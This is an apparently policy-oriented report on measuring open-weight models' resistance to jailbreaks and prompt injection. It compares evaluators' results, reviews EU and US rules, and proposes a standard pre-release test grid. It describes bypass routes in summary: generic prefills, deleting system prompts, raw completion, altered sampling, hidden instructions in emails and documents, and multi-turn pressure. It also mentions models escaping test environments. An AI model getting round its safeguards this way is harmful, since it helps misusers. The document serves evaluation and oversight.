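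Picking the best of 30 attacks can also inflate the result by chance, unless the tester measures the chosen attack again on new material. CAISI guarded against this in its tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, calendar events or documents that a model reads while working for someone else. It picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another.

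The number of attempts varies even within a single evaluator's results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, it gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, according to iAfrica. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, a result of 64.7% would mean about 6.7% per attack. Comparing the two sets of figures directly would make models look much worse at resisting prompt injection than at refusing to help with weapons, but part of that gap comes from the extra attempts.

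Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. This is far more human effort than any developer's red team described so far. But Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so the result covers only what people can do through user messages, which is part of what they could do with the weights.

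Cisco's test is narrower but focuses on open models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 adversarial messages to each of eight open-weight models and used a language model to judge the answers. They warn that the judge produces both false positives and false negatives, and that repeating a prompt may raise the attack success rate.

Most of these tests use a model as grader, so the results depend on what the grader looks for. CAISI counts answers that are "fully compliant" and separately measures how many relevant keywords they contain. For GLM-5.2, the most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its answers to malicious cybersecurity requests, which a compliance rate alone would not have shown. When Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, it found that the visible answer could be a refusal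 while the reasoning contained the disallowed content, and that standard benchmarks scored this as a pass.

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. One of the public tests is adapted from *FORTRESS*, for which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues wrote 1,010 adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, each with a harmless counterpart and four to seven yes-or-no questions for the grader. The index averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals, so two models with the same score could still comply with harmful requests at quite different rates.

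| | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to open models | Weights on its own servers | Weights run locally | Not on the tracker's main page | Black box, through Cisco's testing product |
| Settings disclosed | Recommended system prompt and sampling, maximum thinking, 8-bit precision | No safety classifiers | Not on the main page, which links to a separate methodology | One standard environment for all models |
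| Adversarial condition | Public jailbreaks; hidden instructions | Common adversarial techniques | Single messages and long conversations; hidden instructions | Single messages and long conversations |
| Attempts | Best of 30 jailbreaks for each model | Five tests combined into one score | One for weapons; 15 for hidden instructions | 1,024 single messages per model |
| Grading | Full compliance, and relevant detail | Refusals weighted above harmless answers | Chance that the safeguards break | Language model as judge |
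| Interests | US government body with a mandate to assess Chinese models | Nvidia and Microsoft helped write its list of risks | Security company; Nvidia co-developed 12 benchmarks | Cisco sells the testing product |

### The same model in different hands

The gpt-oss models allow the best comparison between a developer and outsiders, because several groups have tested them.

| Tester | Model | Condition | Harmful answers |
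|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20b | Known jailbreaks added to its own refusal tests | 1.8–4.0%, by category |
| Chang and colleagues | 20b | Single adversarial messages | 6.35% |
| Chang and colleagues | 20b | Conversations of several turns | 39.66% |
| NBC News | 20b and 120b together | 250 harmful requests, with a jailbreak | 97.2% |
| FAR.AI | 120b | 179 harmful requests, with the best generic prefill | 92.2% |

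Chang and colleagues consider their single-message result roughly consistent with OpenAI's. Their rate is higher than the rate in any of OpenAI's four categories, but Cisco also counts other failures, such as revealing a confidential system prompt, which gpt-oss-20b did fairly often in OpenAI's tests. The two results are probably about as close as could be expected from tests that used different requests.

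The NBC News figure, which comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Both testers added jailbreaks to harmful requests. The figures most likely differ because OpenAI used known jailbreaks, while NBC News needed only one that worked. These models can reach a rate above 90% without a prefill.

Outside evaluators also found DeepSeek-R1 much less safe than its developer did. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an updated version, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Knight and colleagues gave R1 a risk score of 78 out of 100, the highest they report, although it also refused almost none of the harmless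 requests. DeepSeek's rating may be fair for direct requests, but not for attacks such as jailbreaking.

Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2 that CAISI could check. In CAISI's own tests, the model refused most of the 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, with or without a jailbreak, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the US ones. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it could work on an attack for up to 300 turns. These tasks have no openly malicious purpose, and defenders do similar work, so this isn't clearly a failure. But it makes the model's refusals of the malicious requests weak evidence of whether it would refuse a hacker who doesn't state a motive.

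NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by CAISI and the UK institute in which Kimi K3 behaved similarly. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor simulated network attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though nobody was defending the network. The institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test can't show whether the public versions of those models would have refused.

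Among other open models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in the November contest, where 11.4% of attempts on it succeeded. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Pressure over several turns raised the attack success rate for all eight models Cisco tested, from an average of 13% to 64%.

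### Are open models less safe than closed ones?

Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, and CAISI's comparisons suggest the same. But CAISI and Artificial Analysis both test closed models as offered to the public, which can include filters, and test open models without filters. These comparisons are more useful to a reader worried about misuse than to a company that would run the open model behind its own filter. That company can't tell from CAISI's figures whether the US models refused more because of their training or because of the software around them.

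The pattern also has many exceptions. On FORTRESS, the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66, not far below DeepSeek-R1's, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. NBC News bypassed the safeguards of the closed GPT-5-mini in 49% of attempts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July 2026, FAR.AI needed less than $300 to find a jailbreak that worked across a category of dangerous requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less than $60 on Grok 4.5, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

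*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that open and closed models have similar safety scores overall, except in biology. It covers a broad range of models, whereas the largest differences appear when open models are compared with a few of the best-defended closed ones. If the configuration is unchanged, who developed a model seems to matter at least as much as whether its weights are public.

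### Who is doing the testing

Cisco has the clearest commercial interest. Chang and colleagues ran the tests with a Cisco product and state that the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". Their numbers may well be sound, but their explanations deserve more caution. For example, they suggest that Gemma's low attack success rate in long conversations reflects Google's emphasis on safety, but they tested a version with only 1 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to follow a complicated attack.

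Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, but its model came last on one of the tracker's tests, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. However, the tracker's 2 December changelog includes results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan may be evaluating some of its own work.

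Artificial Analysis decided which harms its index should cover first with help from some of the companies that have a stake in the scores, including model developers such as Nvidia and Microsoft and security firms such as Cisco and Gray Swan. CAISI has no product to sell, but the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". The GLM-5.2 report is more measured and notes where the model did well.

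CAISI and Gray Swan keep many of their test requests private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly. They could publish the system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning level and access route without revealing the requests. A developer could then check whether a surprising result came from the model or from how the evaluator ran it.

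## What do standards and laws require?

EU rules come closest to requiring tests of the configurations that hostile users would choose. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" when they evaluate a model. But the Code doesn't mention chat templates, prefilled answers or sampling settings. The strictest duties cover only the largest models. Developers report the details to a regulator, and the public may get only a summary.

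### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act binds companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. They must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists as evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, reporting of serious incidents and protection against cyberattacks.

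Systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models.

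Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, though their developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The requirements to record evaluations apply almost entirely to models with systemic risk. In the Code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) notes that one section of the Act's documentation annex applies only to these models, and the Code meets that section by having developers describe their evaluations. EU law therefore doesn't require developers of most open-weight models to record their safety tests or the settings used in them.

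To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a free and open-source licence as well as published weights. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, while 17.8% had custom licences that restrict how people may use the model. Developers who use these custom licences may find it hard to claim the exemption.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The later deadline applies to Llama 2 and the original DeepSeek-R1.

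### Which open-weight models pass the thresholds

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, anyone can estimate the training compute with a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The table applies the rule to three models whose developers published both figures. California's threshold, in the last column, is ten times the EU's.

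| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above EU threshold ($10^{25}$)? | Above California threshold ($10^{26}$)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |

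It is harder to tell whether the newest models pass the legal thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, but models this large normally use only a small share of their parameters for each token (about 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3). If both new models were trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as V3, they would pass the EU threshold if they used more than 56 billion parameters per token, which is 3.5% of V4-Pro's total or 2% of K3.1 Pro's. To pass California's threshold, V4-Pro would have to use more than 35% and K3.1 Pro more than 20%. On these assumptions, both models probably count as systemic-risk models in the EU, and neither is likely to fall under California's law.

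DeepSeek-R1 builds on V3, so it is probably below the EU threshold. Yet an updated version of R1 did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test. A compute threshold can't identify models like this because compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is separate from how readily it complies with harmful requests. Basing the threshold on capability is defensible, since a compliant model that knows little can't do much damage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

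### What signatories agree to test

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In September 2026, the Commission listed Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and all five have released open-weight models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia were not on the list.

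The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In the chapter, "model elicitation" means technical work that brings out the full range of what a model can do, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, extra tools and more computing time per answer. Signatories must at least match what relevant misusers could achieve and "match the expected use context". The first duty suggests testing adversarial configurations, and the second suggests testing the default configuration and the ones that ordinary businesses choose.

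There is a good argument that the first duty covers prefilled answers. The Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If a developer's case for release relies on refusals that a stock prefill would defeat, the developer has not matched what a misuser can do.

A developer might reply that it tried fine-tuning and prompt engineering, which the Code names as examples. This reply is weak if the developer only typed jailbreaks into the user's turn, but strong if the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals, as it did when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, because the test then already assumes that attackers can get past them.

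Signatories also agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they will release the model. The more their case for release depends on the safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them. A developer who argues that a model's refusals make it safe needs much more evidence about those refusals than one who argues that the model is too weak to help with a biological attack.

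For open weights, the second argument is very hard to sustain if enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues contend. The Code's examples of safeguards include two that fit open weights better: filtering the training data, and not making the weights available for download at first. (Its list of risk sources also mentions "model configurations", but the items under that heading are things like tools, computing power and release strategy.)

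The chapter covers a narrower range of harms than most developers' refusal tests. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health and from hateful or violent content, but they only have to analyse the ones they judge systemic. Signatories could therefore skip adversarial tests for self-harm and harassment, for which OpenAI published only default results.

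### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Before releasing a covered model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the developer wants the model to behave, which includes listing the topics it should refuse and "providing the system prompt". A developer could meet this requirement without disclosing whether the safety tests used that prompt.

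Other requirements come closer to covering the missing information. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and explain how the testers elicited and scored the model and how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited, which is similar to reporting both default and worst-case results.

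Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code doesn't specify whether the samples must show the full token sequence or only the request and the answer. Only the full sequence would show the AI Office the system message, the template and any prefill.

The glossary suggests disclosing the parameters of the test environment and repeating tests under different conditions, for example with stronger prompts or different safeguards. A developer who did all this would produce much of the information needed to compare configurations. But these are examples of how to demonstrate rigour, so a signatory can demonstrate it in other ways.

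Signatories have to publish much less. They publish a summary of the report only "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", with high-level descriptions of the results, and can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. An application builder may therefore learn that a developer considers its model acceptable without learning the temperature, reasoning level or system prompt used in the tests behind that judgement. There is much less reason to keep those three settings private than to keep a working jailbreak private.

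Signatories can skip the summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process. A developer would struggle to rely on this exception when publishing the weights of a model it used to host behind an external filter. Losing the filter is a difference in safeguards, and the exception does not apply if there are known differences that could materially increase the risk.

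### Duties that change once the weights are public

A signatory normally has to give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends a shorter one with its reasons for going ahead. After a late report on a hosted model, the Office could still have the developer change the service, but if the weights are open, thousands of people may have copies before the Office sees any test results.

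The remedies have the same weakness. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories agree to restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary", but taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates another timing problem because it excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out. Huxiu is concerned with models that escape during internal tests. For open weights, the exclusion makes it uncertain how far the Act's testing duties apply before publication, the only period when a developer can still act on the results.

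The Code adapts some duties to open weights. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model to help with monitoring after release, and they can do this by publishing the weights. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful. Publishing only the refusal-trained model doesn't provide that, so an open-weight developer may still have to give evaluators a second version privately.

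Security duties, by contrast, end when the weights become public, since there is no longer anything to steal. They also don't apply to models less capable than at least one open-weight model, so each strong open release exempts weaker closed models from them.

Finally, signatories must update the report if new evidence seriously undermines their case for release. A finding like FAR.AI's prefill result for Kimi K3.1 Pro could be a reason to update it if the developer's case relied on refusals. Moonshot hasn't signed, so it has made no such commitment.

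### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. The firm adds that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

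The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. According to Arab 48, Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission didn't name them.

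In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and could also open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges the EU to go further, with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories argue that the strictest duties currently depend on what developers say about themselves.

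Officials have described questions about incidents, outside testers and monitoring, but not about the settings used to produce safety results. The AI Office could ask about settings without any new law, because it can request any additional information needed to show compliance. A developer who gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

EU bodies can also test open weights themselves. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, without negotiating special access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also experimenting with several. But they can't learn from the weights which system prompts, templates or prefills the developer tried before release.

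### US laws and guidance

In the United States, binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Huxiu, this total includes later training. The law requires developers to disclose safety risks, and the main disclosures are due when they deploy a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

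Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) goes further by covering a model's development as well as its deployment. According to Huxiu, these state laws regulate the training process indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. An auditor could in principle check which configurations a developer tested, but readers of a public summary usually can't. New York also has a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act.

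If the estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro are roughly right, a threshold of $10^{26}$ leaves out some of the most capable open-weight models. The revenue test may further limit which developers have the extra duties, since a developer that gives its models away can have a very capable model but modest revenue.

Federal guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a first draft of AI 800-2, which describes practices for making benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible. The same aims would support reporting the settings used in a refusal test. NIST has also drafted AI 800-1, which gives guidance on managing misuse risk.

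### International guidance, the UK and China

Official guidance on evaluation can leave out refusals. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that explicitly excludes "red-team testing" and refusal testing. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. These omissions are a reasonable way to keep a technical document short, but a developer could follow the document and still have no official advice on which system prompt to use when measuring harmful compliance.

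| Instrument | Legal force | Models covered | Test conditions | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, basic duties | Binding | General-purpose models; documentation exemption for free and open-source ones | No adversarial testing required | No safety results required |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Binding | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations, open or closed | Evaluation and adversarial testing | The AI Office |
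| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Systemic-risk models from signatories | Match misusers' methods and expected use | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Above $10^{26}$ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | No standard configuration | The public, when the model is deployed |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Language models | Practices for automated benchmarks | No duty to publish |
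| NAAIMES guidance | Voluntary | AI systems in general | Refusal and red-team tests left out | No duty to publish |

STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, lists the details developers should publish about their chemical and biological evaluations. This could make those results easier to check, but the standard wasn't written for refusal tests on everyday harms.

The UK has relied on testing more than on rules. Its AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which compared national approaches in July 2025, found no UK framework aimed at open weights. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services applied to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these measures dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour. A Chinese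 developer could therefore satisfy them with a well-filtered service and publish the weights without anyone having reported how the model behaves without the filter. DeepSeek did report R1's results with and without the filter, but Özcan and colleagues identify no rule that required this.

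## What would a standard adversarial test before release contain?

A standard adversarial test could send the same requests to an open-weight model under six configurations and report each configuration's results in a row on the model card. It would take about 24,000 model calls and cost roughly $40 in computing at a typical price. EU rules let the developer choose the configurations. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards and the safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed also leave most of that choice open, but parts of both are worth borrowing.

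### What the proposals have in common

Researchers have complained about the lack of a common test for some years. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) noted that developers reported capability benchmarks in a fairly standard way, but that safety evaluations largely had no standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against such misuse work or how they compare across models.

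The broadest review of how open-weight models are evaluated comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They checked 37 families of open-weight models, released from 2025 to April 2026, against the four "proportional evaluation" approaches they propose. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

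A standard that 36 of 37 families miss might just be too strict. But the ten-model survey by Casper and colleagues, which found a test under tampering only for gpt-oss, suggests that the gap is real. (Stephen Casper worked on both, so they aren't fully independent.)

Several proposals focus on changes to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release, and would extend worst-case analysis to pruning, model merging and other alterations. This approach is sensible but hard to standardise, because the result of fine-tuning depends on the data, the number of training steps and the skill of whoever runs it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

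A configuration is much easier to standardise than fine-tuning because a second tester can copy it exactly. Developers could therefore agree on a test of configurations now and keep fine-tuning as a separate test, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The Minimal Standard, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, covers jailbreaks. Under the definition in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a developer should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

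To test this, they collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. On each of four models, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. A jailbreak counts as "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even after 1,000 random tries with no successes, up to 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or about 300,000, could be universal jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the standard as a floor because a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails lacks defences that its competitors already use.

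As written, the standard fits open-weight models badly. All four models in the test were hosted, and much of FAR.AI's advice is to add filters and monitors around the model, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. The standard's list of the parts of the input that an attack can use includes the system prompt, earlier turns, the user's message, tools and follow-up messages, but not the start of the model's current answer, so a developer could pass without testing a prefill.

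FAR.AI could adapt the standard by testing the weights without filters and adding prefills to the list. Many open models would then fail, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the 75% threshold is not impossible to meet, because the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next stayed below it on average, even with a prefill fitted to the model.

### The safety card

The developer fills in the safety card, which has no pass mark. For harmful requests, the card has a space to describe the "observed behavior" in each scenario, and the sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". For jailbreaks, the developer ticks boxes, such as one for resisting role-play, and can add a success rate.

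The boxes have no thresholds, so two developers could both tick "resists" even if one's model resists 60% of the time and the other's 99%. The system prompt appears only in a question about whether users can make the model reveal it.

The card has no fields for test settings, but a table of results by configuration would fit easily in its section on quantitative evidence. Chae and colleagues make that section optional because they give more weight to where a model's behaviour came from, such as whether it learned its refusals from another company's model. That history is useful, but a builder can't learn from it how the model will behave when she deletes the system prompt.

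The card covers altered copies better, stating that the results apply only to one specific release and that anyone who significantly modifies the model must test it again. A short standard test would make retesting realistic for someone who publishes a 4-bit copy and has no safety team.

### Six configurations

The table below shows a possible grid. Each row for the instruction-tuned model changes one thing from the default, so a tester can attribute any difference to that change.

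| Configuration | What the tester does | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Follows the developer's published instructions, with no external filter | Closest to what a careful builder runs |
| No system prompt | Removes the recommended prompt and keeps the chat template | Llama 3 70B's rate was 35% without a prompt and 19% with a safety prompt |
| Generic prefill | Starts the final answer with one fixed text, the same for every request and model | Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate rose from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% |
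| Raw completion | Sends the request with no markers | Llama 2-Chat 7B's rate rose from 14% to 44%, while Llama 3 8B's stayed the same |
| Altered sampling | Sets the temperature to 1.5 and removes the top-p and top-k limits | Rare harmful answers become more common when someone asks repeatedly |
| Base model, if released | Puts five harmless worked examples before each request | Builders who start from it get none of the refusal training |

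The default row leaves out external filters because many people who download a model will run it without any. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says people who run a model this way want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". If the developer also publishes a filter, a second default row can show the result with the filter running.

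Some models need small adjustments. For gpt-oss, "no system prompt" should mean removing the developer message but keeping the system message, because the system message sets the reasoning level. If a developer recommends no system prompt, the first two rows would be identical, so the tester could use a generic prompt for the second.

Reasoning models need two prefill rows, one for the final answer and one for the reasoning, because gpt-oss-120b's results differed so much between them. Developers should also add a row for the non-default mode if their model can run with reasoning on or off, and a row for each compressed copy they publish.

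Changing one setting at a time misses attacks that combine changes. A hostile user can delete the system prompt, raise the temperature and prefill the answer all at once, which might work better than any single change. The grid also has no row for a hostile system prompt. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test by Struppek and colleagues, an attack that used both the system and user messages succeeded 99.6% of the time after about 45 minutes of work. Including every combination would make the grid too large, so these cases are better left to a tester who can search freely.

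### What the grid would cost

Suppose the test set has 400 harmful requests, 200 harmless requests worded to look dangerous, and 200 ordinary questions with known answers. The second group shows how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the third shows whether it still works properly in each configuration. With five answers to each request, the six rows need

$$(400 + 200 + 200) \times 5 \times 6 = 24{,}000 \text{ model calls}$$

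If each call uses 2,000 tokens for the input and answer combined, and a grader model then reads the same amount, the total is 96 million tokens. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that performance comparable to GPT-4 costs about $0.40 per million tokens. At that price, the whole grid costs about $38.

A large reasoning model would cost more to test. If it used ten times as many tokens per answer and each token cost ten times as much, the bill would be about $3,800, which is still very little for a company that can train such a model.

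People's time would probably cost more than the computing. Automatic graders may make different mistakes in different configurations, so someone should check a sample from every row. Checking 5% of the 12,000 answers to harmful requests, at three minutes each, would take 30 hours. The work is also unpleasant, and some weapons questions require an expert.

Four hundred requests are enough to show the differences that matter most. Cautiously counting the five answers to each request as one observation gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a measured rate near 50%, and about 1.4 points for a rate near 2%. Differences between rows are usually more precise because every row uses the same requests. The test could easily miss a one-point effect of temperature, but it would detect a prefill that raises the rate from almost zero to 80%.

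The full test could still be a burden for someone who releases models as a hobby. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. By that principle, a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned copy could run only the default and prefill rows on 100 harmful requests, which takes 1,000 calls, not counting grading.

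### What the card would print

The figures below are invented, but they are in line with results for real models.

| Configuration | Harmful answers, average | Harmful at least once in five | Harmless requests answered | Known-answer questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 5% | 92% | 90% |
| No system prompt | 9% | 16% | 95% | 90% |
| Generic prefill | 81% | 93% | 98% | 62% |
| Raw completion | 12% | 27% | 44% | 41% |
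| Altered sampling | 4% | 13% | 91% | 84% |
| Base model | 58% | 85% | 90% | 71% |

A builder who plans to write her own system prompt can see from the first two rows that the recommended prompt prevents most of the harmful answers but also makes the model refuse a few harmless requests. Someone worried about misuse would look at the prefill row, where the model complies with most harmful requests but has lost much of its accuracy. Its harmful answers may therefore contain more mistakes than a reader would expect from the 81%.

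The model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in the raw completion format, so the 12% for that format is less reassuring than it looks. For altered sampling, the second column matters more than the first, because it rises from 5% to 13% while the average rises by only two points.

Under the table, the card should list the details needed to repeat the test. It can describe the prefill by type and length without including its text.

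### Training to the test

With a fixed grid, developers can't choose an easy version of a condition. Prefills vary so much in effectiveness that the results would be nearly meaningless if each developer picked its own.

Fixed tests also show changes between versions. FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that the number of expert-assembled universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. The newer model had a similar number or more in the other four domains, so a developer who repeated only the biology test would have overstated the progress.

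The problem with a fixed test is that developers can train their models on its exact text. Something similar already happens with jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions of the underlying techniques.

A low score on the grid also doesn't rule out a worse result under attacks the testers didn't try. Che (2025) points out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the behaviour testers find by trying inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. If the prefill row shows 3%, for example, another prefill might still get 90%.

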